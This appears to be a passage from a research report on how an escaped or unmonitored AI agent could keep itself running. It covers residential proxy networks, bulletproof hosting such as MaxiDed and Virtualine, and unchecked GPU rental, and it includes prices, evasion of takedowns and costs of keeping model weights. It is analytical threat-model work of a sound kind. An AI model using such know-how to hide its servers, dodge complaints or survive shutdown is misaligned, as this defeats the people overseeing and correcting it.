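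*Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) repeated the probing method on two services and found 2.12 million addresses with 58.5 million probes. The researchers wanted to include a third service but could not pass its background check. Such counts cover only services that will sell to researchers, and presumably miss some that sell only to customers they already know.

The most widely reported recent figure comes from the Digital Citizens Alliance, which estimated in June 2026 that proxy networks include more than 20 million US internet connections. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Alliance and an investigation firm, risk3sixty, analysed seven providers and tracked addresses for 30 days. The estimate counts connections identified by address, so it does not mean that 20 million homes contain a compromised device. The Alliance published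 it to launch an awareness campaign, so it had no incentive to choose a low number.

Corrons and Rubín looked for proxy software from 18 providers on Windows computers that Gen protects, rather than sending traffic through proxies. In September 2026 they found about 56,000 active users in the United States, hundreds of times fewer than the Alliance's estimate. Both figures could be right, because Gen's covers only its own customers and leaves out televisions, phones, routers and proxy code buried inside other apps. Gen's data is a better guide to how concentrated the business is than to its size. Bright Data, Hola and NetNut made up about 94% of the installations, and Bright Data itself grew out of Hola.

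An agent could use fewer addresses at a given moment than these numbers suggest, because some devices go offline at night and other customers are using some of the others. But even the lowest estimates are in the millions, and a single agent would hardly need more than a few thousand. If an agent ran short of network access, it would more likely be because it had lost a supplier than because there were too few residential addresses.

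### What a gigabyte costs

Providers usually charge for residential proxies by the gigabyte of traffic. In 2017, Mi and colleagues estimated that a gigabyte cost at least $15. One service they bought charged $25 a gigabyte, having raised its price from $3 in six months. On August 13, 2026, Serpent API, a scraping-tool company, compared the published rates of ten providers and found prices from $0.49 to $4.90 a gigabyte, according to Rijo. Minimum purchases make small orders more expensive than those rates.

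Most of the recent fall in prices came between 2023 and 2025, when they dropped by up to 70%, according to Proxyway. The main providers' prices have since steadied and begun to rise again. In the grey market, where the origin of the addresses is doubtful, a gigabyte can still cost $0.30 or less. Synthient gives the lowest price charged by the operators of the Kimwolf botnet as "0.20 cents" a gigabyte, which probably means 20 cents. They also offered unlimited traffic for $1,400 a month. Stolen addresses are not always the cheapest, as five gigabytes through another botnet, BADBOX 2.0, cost $13.64, or about $2.73 a gigabyte, well within the range of the openly advertised services.

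Very large customers pay much less. Alarum Technologies reported revenue of $11.7 million for the first quarter of 2026 and traffic of more than 50 petabytes a month. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so the company earned less than 8 cents per gigabyte. In early 2025, it carried about 5 petabytes a month and earned $7.1 million in the quarter, or about 47 cents per gigabyte. These averages include the company's other products as well as proxies, so they are not quoted prices. They also depend on a few buyers, since six customers supplied half of NetNut's revenue in 2025. An agent buying a few gigabytes would pay the retail price. The figures predate July 2026, when the FBI seized domains associated with NetNut and disrupted part of its service, according to a notice on Webull.

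### Who else is buying

Online retail, where companies track competitors' prices and stock, is still the most common use among the providers Proxyway surveyed. Other customers check that advertisements appear where they should. Most of the recent growth has come from AI, as developers collect web pages to train models and AI products look things up while answering questions. Alarum Technologies attributes the tenfold rise in its traffic largely to AI work, including work for leading model developers. Bright Data said in November 2025 that AI was helping it grow by 50% a year.

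Security researchers doubt that most traffic on these networks is lawful. Synthient's *Victims of Residential Proxies* finds that most of the traffic the company observed passing through proxy SDKs served abuse of banks, advertisers and online shops. It also calls the industry's claims about AI demand overstated. hCaptcha's *Are all residential proxy services criminal organizations?* (2025) describes a similar gap between advertised and observed uses, and Google's researchers say bad actors "overwhelmingly" misuse these networks. hCaptcha has a commercial interest in its finding because it sells protection against automated visitors, while proxy companies have an interest in the opposite finding.

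The two sides may partly be measuring different things. A developer copying large parts of the web can transfer petabytes under a few lawful contracts, while thousands of fraudsters testing stolen passwords use very little data. The business would therefore look mostly lawful if measured in gigabytes, but could look mostly criminal if measured in login attempts. Networks also differ, and one that serves a few large AI customers may not resemble one that sells access to Kimwolf's devices.

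Either kind of customer makes an agent somewhat harder to notice. Providers now expect customers to browse with software, and some are building products specifically for AI agents. Alarum Technologies, for example, planned to launch features for agents in the second half of 2026. An unmonitored agent that visited websites all day would not stand out merely because it was automated.

### What a proxy would do for an agent

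A residential proxy could keep a website owner from finding out which company hosts an agent's server and complaining to it. The proxy provider still knows the server's address, because it needs the address to send pages back. If the provider keeps logs, an investigator who obtains them can trace the traffic to the server. The agent therefore has to trust the provider, which may be a botnet operator or a firm under investigation.

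The provider can also close the account. Resellers make this harder, because the company that runs the network may know only the reseller. One reseller that Mi and colleagues tested took Bitcoin and made no background check, although the company whose network it resold did check its own customers. That company could still cut off the reseller, but it would also lose the reseller's honest customers.

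A proxy only relays traffic, so the agent still needs machines to run on. However, TrendAI reports that certain providers in East Asia already load separate software modules onto household devices to perform specific tasks. A small program might run that way, but a $40 television box is unsuitable for a large language model, and its owner can unplug it.

Rotating residential proxies are poorly suited to long-lived accounts. People usually log in to a bank or an email service from a few familiar places, but an agent on a rotating proxy appears at a different home each time. Even a session that keeps one address commonly ends within two hours. Providers also rent fixed residential addresses by the month, which would look more consistent, but if a site blocks that address, the agent is locked out until it rents another.

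Cost limits some uses much more than others. An agent that loads a thousand three-megabyte web pages a day would use 90 gigabytes in a 30-day month. Moving the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters once, at two bytes per parameter, would use about 800 gigabytes.

| Price per gigabyte | A month of browsing (90 GB) | One large transfer (800 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 (grey market) | $27 | $240 |
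| $0.49 (lowest advertised rate in August 2026) | $44 | $392 |
| $4.00 (an assumed retail price) | $360 | $3,200 |
| $4.90 (highest advertised rate in August 2026) | $441 | $3,920 |

Running a mid-size model around the clock on rented processors at $1 to $8 an hour would cost $720 to $5,760 a month. Proxies for ordinary browsing would cost less, even at the highest price in the table. Sending model weights or large stolen files through residential proxies would be expensive at retail prices and slow on many home connections, but an agent would seldom need to do it. Anyone can download an open-weight model directly, and an agent would have no reason to block traffic between its own servers.

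### What would change the estimates

For people who think the markets are enough, the value of proxies depends on how many separate pools of devices the brands draw on. Researchers could test this by buying from a hundred sellers in the same hour. If they kept reaching the same devices, an agent would have far fewer independent suppliers than it seems. If most of the new sellers had their own devices, losing one network would matter little.

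Sceptics would have reason to reconsider if household addresses let an agent get much more done. The studies by Mi and colleagues, the Digital Citizens Alliance and Gen count addresses, software or attacks, but do not measure how often websites accept an automated visitor. Alarum Technologies claims a success rate above 85%, but gives no figure for the same requests sent from a data centre. A direct test would give one agent the same tasks from household and data-centre addresses. If the agent completed nearly as many from the data centre, or if websites blocked it for its behaviour whichever address it used, residential proxies would be worth little to it even at 30 cents a gigabyte.

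Whether buying addresses is secondary depends on what intruders do once they have stolen access. OpenAI's models relayed traffic through an outside account in July 2026 without paying for a proxy. If capable intruders usually do the same, cheap household addresses mainly help agents that cannot break in anywhere. If intruders with plenty of stolen servers still pay for household addresses, theft does not replace this market, and even a skilled agent would probably be a customer.

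## Bulletproof hosting: how providers stay online, what they charge and what they can host

Besides network access, an agent needs a machine that stays on. Any hosting company could rent it one and would have little reason to object until somebody complained. Bulletproof hosts charge extra to allow activity that draws complaints. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in *“Bulletproof” hosting providers* (2025), calls the name "pure marketing" and considers these companies as easy to disrupt as other hosts. The best evidence on this comes from MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host whose seized records Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) studied in *Platforms in Everything*. MaxiDed's customers paid mainly for permission to do things that draw complaints, and they bore the loss when someone else shut down their servers.

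### The path of a complaint

A bank that discovers a copy of its login page on a server can look up the server's address in a public register, find the company that holds it and send a complaint. An ordinary host would normally investigate and remove the page. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) describes vigilant hosts that often remove malicious content within hours, others that respond slowly and selectively, and bulletproof hosts that seem to ignore every notice.

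A bulletproof host can stall a complaint by not answering it. Some hosts demand onerous paperwork before they will act on a police request, according to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide for network defenders from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. Many also use servers in countries that are lenient about cybercrime, where a foreign court order may not be enforceable.

In October 2026 the FBI seized the domain where a host called Virtualine sold its services, which did not in itself give the FBI control of Virtualine's servers. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), alleges that Virtualine had been hosting a forum that sold sexual images of adults and minors. Complaints began in January 2026, about a month after the forum moved to Virtualine, and came from police in Germany, Canada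 and Australia, an American child-protection centre and a victim's lawyer. Virtualine claimed in its advertisements to forbid material involving children, but it kept the forum online and helped the forum's operators build a second site. That site was still running when the department announced the seizure, about nine months after the complaints began.

If a host ignores a complaint, the complainant can turn to its upstream providers, the companies that may own its building, servers or IP addresses, or carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that some of these companies do not know they are supplying a bulletproof host. Once they find out, they may suspend the server even if the host refuses to act.

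Complaints about some hosts go to the upstream provider first. Noroozian and colleagues looked up a sample of MaxiDed's servers in the address register. In 76% of cases, it listed only the ordinary company that supplied the server, and none of the entries mentioned MaxiDed. A victim would therefore have complained to the supplier, which might well have acted. MaxiDed forwarded complaints to its customers and, sometimes for a fee, got those customers back online after a suspension.

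### Whom each kind of host depends on

Some bulletproof hosts have their own data centre in a tolerant country. According to *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), by the security company Intel 471, this was the usual arrangement in the early days of the trade. A more recent example is Media Land, a Russian group under American, British and Australian sanctions, whose affiliates include a data centre company. A host with its own data centre has no landlord to evict it, but it still needs other networks to carry its traffic. Noroozian and colleagues report that most of the earlier hosts that went down did so because their upstream providers cut them off. Abuse was also so concentrated on these hosts' networks that defenders could recognise and block a whole network at once.

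The host also depends on its own government's tolerance. In late April 2026, a customer complained on a crime forum that the hosting service run by the man behind Media Land had been down for several days. Intel 471 then found a Russian court record showing that the operator had appealed against house arrest. The charges concerned payment fraud, not hosting, so the case does not show that Russia had turned against bulletproof hosts. Regular customers abandoned the service anyway.

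Other hosts resell servers that belong to ordinary companies. CISA says this is increasingly common and that some of the resold machines are stolen. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found resellers advertising that they used the infrastructure of well-known hosts, and noted that criminals, like honest customers, often choose hosts because their servers are very cheap. A reseller depends on companies that would mostly prefer not to have its business, but it is protected by having many of them to choose from.

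A host can also lease ranges of internet addresses, sometimes through front companies, and rent them to criminals. It depends on whoever holds the addresses, on the registries that issue network numbers, and on the networks that agree to carry its traffic. A front company hides the host's identity from these suppliers. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes a Virtualine advertisement from March 2026 for an "additional protection plan", under which a customer who had attracted an official request would move to a shell company with no visible link to Virtualine. Authorities can still seize the servers after a change of company. Dutch investigators said that another company took over the infrastructure of Stark Industries, a host under EU sanctions, as Martin (2026) reports in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*. The investigators arrested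 two men and seized 800 servers in May 2026.

A host that kept all its servers in one building would not suit an agent that wanted ten independent servers. A reseller could spread the ten across ordinary companies, one at each, so no single company could shut them all down. But the agent would still have one account with one seller, and could lose all ten if that seller disappeared.

### Inside MaxiDed

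Dutch and Thai police shut MaxiDed down in May 2018 and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. Police rebuilt its administrative system from the seized servers, and Noroozian and colleagues analysed the database, which covered more than seven years of offers, orders and payments. They had good reason to trust the data because it agreed with evidence from a police wiretap and with archived copies of MaxiDed's online shop. They also checked the wholesale prices of more than 50 servers against the suppliers' websites, and the prices matched.

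MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers from ordinary hosts, and had no network or IP addresses of its own. It listed the kinds of abuse each merchant would accept. Customers did not know the merchants existed. Many merchants had no special arrangement with the hosts. They copied offers from the hosts' retail sites, added a markup and bought the server only after the customer had paid.

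The servers came from 394 companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold, but the merchants had hundreds of alternatives if any of the 15 refused to supply them. Moldova had the most tolerant servers, followed by Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the Netherlands. Criminals evidently did not need a server in a lawless country if the server's owner did not know what it was for.

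Supply was much more concentrated among the merchants. Two of them offered 89% of the tolerant servers and made 70% of the sales. Arresting those two would probably have disrupted MaxiDed more than persuading a dozen hosts to cooperate, but Noroozian and colleagues doubt that anyone could have identified the two merchants without the internal records.

MaxiDed had no shortage of servers, so an agent looking for a few would not have had to compete for them. Merchants listed 14,931 packages that explicitly allowed some form of abuse, and customers only ever bought about 20% of them. MaxiDed had 6,782 paying customers in seven years and at most 1,620 active servers at one time, including those sold for ordinary use.

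An agent would not have needed an introduction to MaxiDed either, because the company advertised on the open web. Before the takedown, one of the researchers used its public chat to ask for servers to run malware, send spam and control a botnet. Staff offered suitable machines and explained that they left those uses off the public list.

### What customers paid, and what they got for it

The median price of a virtual server was $25 a month if the seller forbade abuse and $35 if the seller allowed it. For a dedicated server, the medians were $95 and $146. Sellers that allowed abuse thus charged 40% to 54% more, a far smaller premium than researchers had assumed from scattered earlier reports.

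The price depended on what the customer wanted to do. The table groups each server by the riskiest activity its seller allowed. The prices include both virtual and dedicated servers, so some of the increase in price with risk may reflect bigger machines.

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Shut down early | Median days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
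| File sharing, streaming, pirated software or adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| Relays that hide a user's location, or dedicated file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Gambling, link spam, counterfeit medicines or ignoring copyright notices | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
| Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Sending traffic with a false return address, as in some flooding attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

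Customers paid in advance and got no refund if a server went down early, so they took shorter leases for riskier work. Early shutdowns seem to have cost them only about 1% to 7% of their rent, based on the share of servers lost multiplied by the median time lost.

Servers sold for lawful use went down early almost as often as those sold for abuse, because some customers abused them too. MaxiDed's staff disapproved because they thought these customers should have bought a more expensive package. The surcharge evidently did little to stop the company that owned the machine from shutting it down. Noroozian and colleagues suggest replacing the term "bulletproof hosts" with "agile abuse enablers".

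Blocklists also posed little threat. In 2017, MaxiDed's customers used 906 server addresses, and no industry list the researchers checked for that year flagged more than 40 of them. The lists caught more of the domain names hosted there, but still a minority. Some of those servers may not have been used for abuse, so the lists' true failure rate is uncertain.

MaxiDed itself made little money. It kept 20% of each merchant's sale, so it got about $29 from a $146 server, and the merchant had to pay the ordinary host out of the remaining $117. MaxiDed's total revenue was about $3.4 million. After payments to merchants and hosts, it had roughly $280,000 left to cover seven years of staff, offices and equipment. The company lost money in 2017 and 2018.

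MaxiDed's owners made much more from DepFile, a file-sharing business that became a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile made about $4.4 million in profit between 2013 and 2018 while running on servers obtained through MaxiDed, and left some $400,000 of MaxiDed's invoices unpaid. Noroozian and colleagues argue that margins as thin as MaxiDed's make such hosts vulnerable to even a small rise in costs. That may be true of a host that depends on its hosting income, but DepFile's profits gave MaxiDed's owners good reason to keep it open at a loss.

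### Prices and payments since 2018

MaxiDed's prices are at least eight years old, and newer evidence is more about payments than prices. Virtualine accepted bitcoin through an option whose name advertised that it had no money-laundering checks. Prosecutors say Virtualine tried to disguise where the money came from, but Martin says some payments could still be traced to criminal groups. An agent's bitcoin payments to a host could therefore be traceable even if neither of them gave a name.

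Martin also reports that American prosecutors have charged three alleged operators in the Media Land case and put victims' losses at about $62 million. That figure measures the harm customers did, not what the host earned. The host's earnings can be far lower, because a criminal may need only a cheap server to steal a great deal of money.

Police pressure since 2025 could have raised or lowered prices. Hosts that have to replace seized machines or set up new companies have higher costs, which a business with MaxiDed's margins could not absorb for long. But Intel 471 describes a market that has become more fragmented as newer sellers replace the old leaders, and more competition usually holds prices down.

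An agent could tolerate a large increase in hosting prices. If the $35 virtual server now cost three times as much, it would be $105 a month, still far below the monthly cost of rented GPUs. Hosting would be a small part of the agent's budget unless the agent needed a great many servers.

### What an agent could keep on such a server

According to Intel 471, bulletproof servers usually host malware control systems, sites where extortionists publish stolen files, phishing pages, criminal shops and forums, spam systems and relays. An agent could keep its control program and files on such servers and use them to relay traffic between its machines. A server with a large disk could also hold a spare copy of the model's weights, even if it was far too slow to run the model.

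It is unclear whether bulletproof hosts offer GPUs for running the model. MaxiDed's customers could ask for more powerful hardware, but Noroozian and colleagues do not mention GPUs. Their data ends in 2018, when few criminals had any use for a large language model, so it cannot show what hosts offer now. None of the uses on Intel 471's 2026 list requires a GPU, but a list of common uses could omit a rare one.

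A bulletproof host that resells other companies' servers could in principle offer GPUs without buying any, but the GPU company could drop it as a customer. A host with its own data centre would have more control, but it would have to buy expensive processors and risk losing them in a raid. If neither kind of host has GPUs to rent, an agent could keep its control program on a bulletproof server and still lose its model when a GPU supplier closed its account.

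Bulletproof hosting would be most useful to an agent that repeatedly drew complaints or that people were already trying to shut down. Many agents would have no use for it. An agent that earned money lawfully and bothered nobody would attract few complaints, and could avoid the surcharge by renting from an ordinary company. Even an agent that caused trouble might manage with an ordinary host that responds slowly to complaints.

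MaxiDed's figures give some idea of how fast such an agent would have to replace servers. About 19% of MaxiDed's riskiest servers went down before the end of a typical 31-day lease. If that rate had stayed constant and customers had kept renewing, half of those servers would have lasted more than three months. An agent with ten of them would have lost about two a month. It could easily have set up two replacements, and a month's rent for both would have been roughly $350.

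The calculation leaves out the day police seized the marketplace, when every customer lost the seller and any unspent money in their MaxiDed account. Noroozian and colleagues expect that the main merchants could have moved to another marketplace, but customers who had never heard of them could not have followed. The rate also comes from human criminals whose victims complained about spam or piracy. Victims and governments might pursue a runaway AI agent harder.

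How a host would respond to that pressure is uncertain. Sceptics expect tolerant hosts to drop a customer who attracts serious attention, but Virtualine kept the forum after complaints from several countries, even though this broke its own rules. However, those rules also banned terrorism, and some of MaxiDed's merchants refused sites critical of governments. Sellers apparently consider which customers could prompt the authorities to act against them, and an agent that alarmed governments might be such a customer.

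### Depending on a criminal seller

Whoever controls a server can usually read what is on it. If an agent kept the secret key to its cryptocurrency there, the host could take the money. A host that found valuable model weights could copy them and offer them to others. Encrypting the disk protects files while the machine is off, but a running program has to hold its keys in memory. Some advocates of self-sovereign agents favour sealed processors, which are meant to address this problem, but an agent could use them only if its host had them.

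Police may also be monitoring a provider while it is still online. For more than two years before they shut MaxiDed down, Dutch investigators tapped the system that held its customer records and messages. Customers kept ordering servers and describing their problems to staff throughout. An agent in their position might have taken two years of uninterrupted service as a sign that the provider was safe.

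A host can also cheat its customers in smaller ways. After one MaxiDed customer's server went down following complaints, the customer protested that staff had known all along what it was for. The staff asked for a $300 "abuse fee" to turn it back on, about twice the median monthly rent for a whole machine. Virtualine also made money from official attention, by selling a protection plan. A host with such a plan profits when its customers are in trouble, and an agent without a backup elsewhere would be in a poor position to bargain.

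Criminal customers have some recourse against bad sellers. The forum where the complaint about the Russian host appeared later banned him, and sellers who want new business have reason to avoid a ban. An agent could presumably complain in the same way, so sceptics would be wrong to say that a customer who cannot sue has no protection. But the ban came after the service had collapsed, and it would not have recovered anyone's files.

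New customers may also find it harder to buy. Intel 471 reports that another long-established seller has gone private, possibly because of the action against its rivals. If this means it sells only to people it already knows, an agent with no history in the trade would have more trouble than a human criminal with old contacts, and would have to use newer sellers that fewer customers can vouch for.

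### Records that could settle the disagreement

Dutch police have seized two large sets of servers since the MaxiDed study, 127 from Zservers in February 2025 and the 800 in the Stark investigation. If the servers contain customer databases, researchers could repeat the study with current data on what hosts charge, how many ordinary companies supply them and whether any hosts rented out GPUs. If hosts rented out many GPU servers, an agent could get most of what it needs from a single kind of seller, which would greatly strengthen the case that markets are enough.

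The collapse of the Russian host's service in April 2026 provides another way to test whether these markets are fragile. Researchers who had recorded which criminal sites used it could check how many came back, and how soon. If most reappeared within days on machines belonging to several unrelated companies, losing even a leading host would interrupt its customers only briefly. If many never returned, or all moved to the same few suppliers, that would be good evidence for the sceptics' view that the markets are fragile.

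The Australian Cyber Security Centre says criminals also break into legitimate hosting services. An agent that could do this reliably might not need a bulletproof host. But if skilled criminals with hundreds of hacked machines still pay for one, they must get something that stolen servers don't provide, such as a machine whose owner won't suddenly clean it up. To find out whether renting is secondary to hacking, investigators would need to record whose machines intruders use for their control programs.

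## Whether an agent could rent the processors it runs on

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that an agent can operate from an ordinary laptop if it sends its requests to a company's model. An agent that runs its own copy of the weights needs GPUs. It could probably rent enough for a small model from sellers who check little about their customers. The largest open-weight models need dozens of linked data-centre GPUs, and few of those appear to be available without an identity check, although nobody seems to have counted them.

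### What a model needs from its hardware

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPU reads the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, from memory and calculates with them. The main version of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 3.35 terabytes a second, according to Spheron, a GPU rental company. Reading the whole memory once therefore takes about 24 milliseconds. If a model fills the memory and uses every parameter for every token, it can write at most about 42 tokens a second for one user.

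Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the calculation and the number of parameters read per token, but it saves little memory because the next token may need different parameters.

A model too big for one GPU has to run on several, which exchange intermediate results all the time. H100s of the main version do this over dedicated links at 900 gigabytes a second, while another version uses a general-purpose connection that carries 128. A home internet line that uploads 100 megabits a second is 72,000 times slower than the dedicated links. A new index of inference hardware in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* accordingly compares memory and communication between chips as well as calculating speed. (Epoch AI is a research group that measures trends in AI.)

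Delay is an even bigger problem than capacity for an agent with scattered machines. Suppose it divides a model's layers among ten machines in different cities, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one to the next. Each token has to pass through all ten, which takes half a second. A 10,000-token piece of reasoning would take about 83 minutes, even if the calculations took no time. Splitting each layer across the machines would be worse, since they would have to exchange results at every layer. With 60 layers, that would take at least three seconds per token.

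The agent could keep all ten machines busy by working on many tasks at once, and its total output might be respectable. But it would still be slow at any one task, such as moving its files when a host threatens to close its account, so ten GPUs in ten homes are a poor substitute for ten in one building.

### The memory arithmetic for Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. The memory needed to hold its weights is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, commonly two. Compressing the weights to one byte or half a byte each saves memory but can make the model less accurate.

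| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | H100s needed to hold them | H100s in full eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | 72 |
| 1 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | 24 |

A working agent needs somewhat more than this, because the GPUs also have to store the text the model is working on.

*SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on engineering inference systems, ran Kimi K3 on 16 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors, each of which has more than twice the memory of an H100. It used eight for another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and four for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The Kimi K3 setup left room for about a million tokens of text at once, so an agent that worked with shorter texts might need fewer processors.

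### The estimate of tens to hundreds of H100s

In March 2026, researchers studying the prospect of fully autonomous hacking agents estimated that a large open-weight model's weights take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes. One of their examples, a model with 480 billion parameters, took up 964 gigabytes uncompressed. Four months later, Kimi K3's weights exceeded 800 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter.

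The same researchers estimated that the first such agent would need tens to hundreds of H100s and tens to hundreds of virtual machines to work on. They assumed a model with between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, and allowed one virtual machine for each human worker the agent replaced. The agent they had in mind could match a sophisticated criminal group and attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human help. An agent that only had to do odd jobs and earn enough to rent its processors might need much less.

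The memory needed just to hold one copy of the weights gives nearly the same range. A model with 1 trillion parameters at one byte each fits on 13 H100s, and one with 10 trillion at two bytes each needs 250. Many agents can share one copy, because a set of GPUs can answer many requests at once, but they all stop if the set goes offline. Ten independent copies would need ten sets, so independent copies of the model cost far more than independent copies of the control program.

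Agents should need less hardware over time. The researchers expected that at first only leading states and similarly well-funded groups could manage a model with 10 trillion parameters, but thought crime syndicates could manage agents that needed 50 to 200 H100s. They cited evidence that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. If that continues, the cost could drop by a factor of 10 to 100 by the time such agents arrive, which they expected in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

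*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls faster, by a factor of five to ten a year. But this is the price customers pay for a model's output, so it also reflects cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition. An agent running its own model gains nothing when AI companies cut their profit margins, so the slower decline in computing is probably the better guide for it.

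### How far a home graphics card lags behind

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost less than $2,500 at the time. Kimi K3 would need 44 of these cards even at half a byte per parameter. But a current small model such as Qwen3.8-27B, which *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) cites, has about 27 billion parameters and takes up about 27 gigabytes at one byte each.

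As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed no newer measurement for single GPUs, but it listed newer ones for open-weight models of any size. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025 and by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In cyber capabilities, they trailed by six to seven months in October 2026. A home GPU can run only the smaller open-weight models, so the models it runs must trail by at least that long in hacking.

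Ahmad Osman gave a slower forecast in a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer. Osman expected a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to fit on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, by late 2027, and called this estimate conservative. If GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models, models that run on a home GPU would trail them by nearly two years.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. If the 6-to-12-month lag holds for hacking, a model of similar ability could run on one gaming GPU between January and July 2027. Osman's forecast puts this later, around the spring of 2028. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real work may be longer than the lag in benchmark scores.

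### Four sources of GPUs

An agent could rent processors from large cloud companies, smaller GPU clouds or peer-to-peer marketplaces that take cryptocurrency, or it could run on its own hardware. It could also try to steal processing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that escaped agents might take over smaller GPU clouds because of their limited security.

| Source | Price in 2026 | Quantity | Scrutiny |
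|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | $6.88 per H100-hour on demand at one of the largest | The most capacity, with limits on each account | Identity checks, fraud controls and suspension for abuse |
| Smaller GPU clouds | Typically $2.74 to $3.99 per H100-hour | Enough for a large model, but often sold out | Varies for small rentals, stricter for long contracts |
| Marketplaces paid in cryptocurrency | No reliable average | Hundreds of H100s claimed by one seller | Often little |
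| Owned hardware | $25,000 to $40,000 per H100 | Limited by money and a wait of 6 to 12 months | Possible vetting by resellers, and people to install it |

The rental prices for the two kinds of cloud date from October 2026. IntuitionLabs compared providers' price lists and found two smaller clouds charging $3.99 an hour, one up from $3.29 in August and the other up from $2.99 in 2025. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 across 34 providers, against $2.74 in an index of completed rentals at smaller clouds. The index gives more weight to large rentals, so a customer renting a few GPUs would probably pay closer to the advertised price. At $3.53, the 40 H100s that hold Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter would cost about $141 an hour, compared with $275 at the large cloud's price.

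Finding 40 available GPUs may be harder than paying for them. The H100 price index in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, but on-demand GPUs were sold out from February to April. Prices for one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and customers who already had on-demand GPUs refused to give them up.

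The shortage continued after the spring. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) stated in September that "GPU supply has gone to zero". The 34 providers that advertised prices in October show that the market had not closed, but a provider can advertise a price without having a machine free.

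This weakens the argument that an agent survives if it replaces copies faster than it loses them. An agent that lost its GPUs in March 2026 might have found nothing to rent, even with plenty of money. It could have reserved capacity in advance, as ordinary companies do, but SemiAnalysis's prices for contracts of three months or more assume that the customer pays 25% up front. Long contracts also tend to involve credit checks.

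Large clouds are the least promising source for an agent without a person behind it, since none of the models in the RepliBench tests could pass their identity checks. These clouds also act on abuse. *Ratio1* (2025), which describes a decentralised computing project, says that Amazon's cloud suspends accounts for hosting illegal content or launching flooding attacks, and that it is unclear what the decentralised projects it examined do in such cases. The Ratio1 project competes with them and has an interest in making them look lax. Its own approach is to verify the people who supply the machines, which makes it easier to remove a bad supplier but does not identify the customers.

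Owning the hardware would protect an agent from a host that closes accounts. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) prices an eight-GPU server at $200,000 to $320,000. That is exactly eight times its price for one GPU, so it may leave out the rest of the server. GMI Cloud rents out GPUs, so it has no obvious reason to understate the cost of buying. Five such servers, enough for Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter, would cost $1 million to $1.6 million before electricity and a building. Buying one GPU costs as much as renting it continuously for about 12 to 20 months at $2.74 an hour. An agent would therefore have to survive for more than a year before buying saved it money, and it would need people it could trust to install the machines.

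### How much of the supply needs no identity check

The best public indication of the size of the unchecked supply comes from a cloud company that let AI agents pay in stablecoins and claimed to have hundreds of H100s for rent. If that meant 300, and all of them were free and properly linked, they could hold seven copies of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter or twelve at half a byte. It is doubtful that they were all free or that they were all properly linked. Other customers were presumably using some of the GPUs, and the figure is the seller's own. Other sellers also take cryptocurrency, so the total must be larger, but researchers who have looked at these marketplaces think it is far smaller than the capacity of the big clouds.

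Adding up every marketplace's listings would probably overstate the supply, because several marketplaces could be reselling the same machines, much as many proxy brands sell the same household addresses. When SemiAnalysis tested a marketplace aimed at cryptocurrency users, it found that one of its two machines was in a conventional cloud company's data centre in Montreal and the other was in a different company's in Melbourne.

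Single GPUs are easier to find than linked servers. On 14 November 2026, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* tracked 98 types of GPU on two marketplaces, with prices starting at less than three cents an hour. Four types with at least 80 gigabytes of memory typically cost between $0.37 and $1.46 an hour and had between 2 and 15 offers each. These counts don't show how many GPUs an agent could rent without being checked, because one offer can include several GPUs and the marketplaces may check their customers. An agent whose model fits on one of these GPUs would need only one offer, while an agent running Kimi K3 would need a seller with at least three full servers of H100s that could exchange data quickly.

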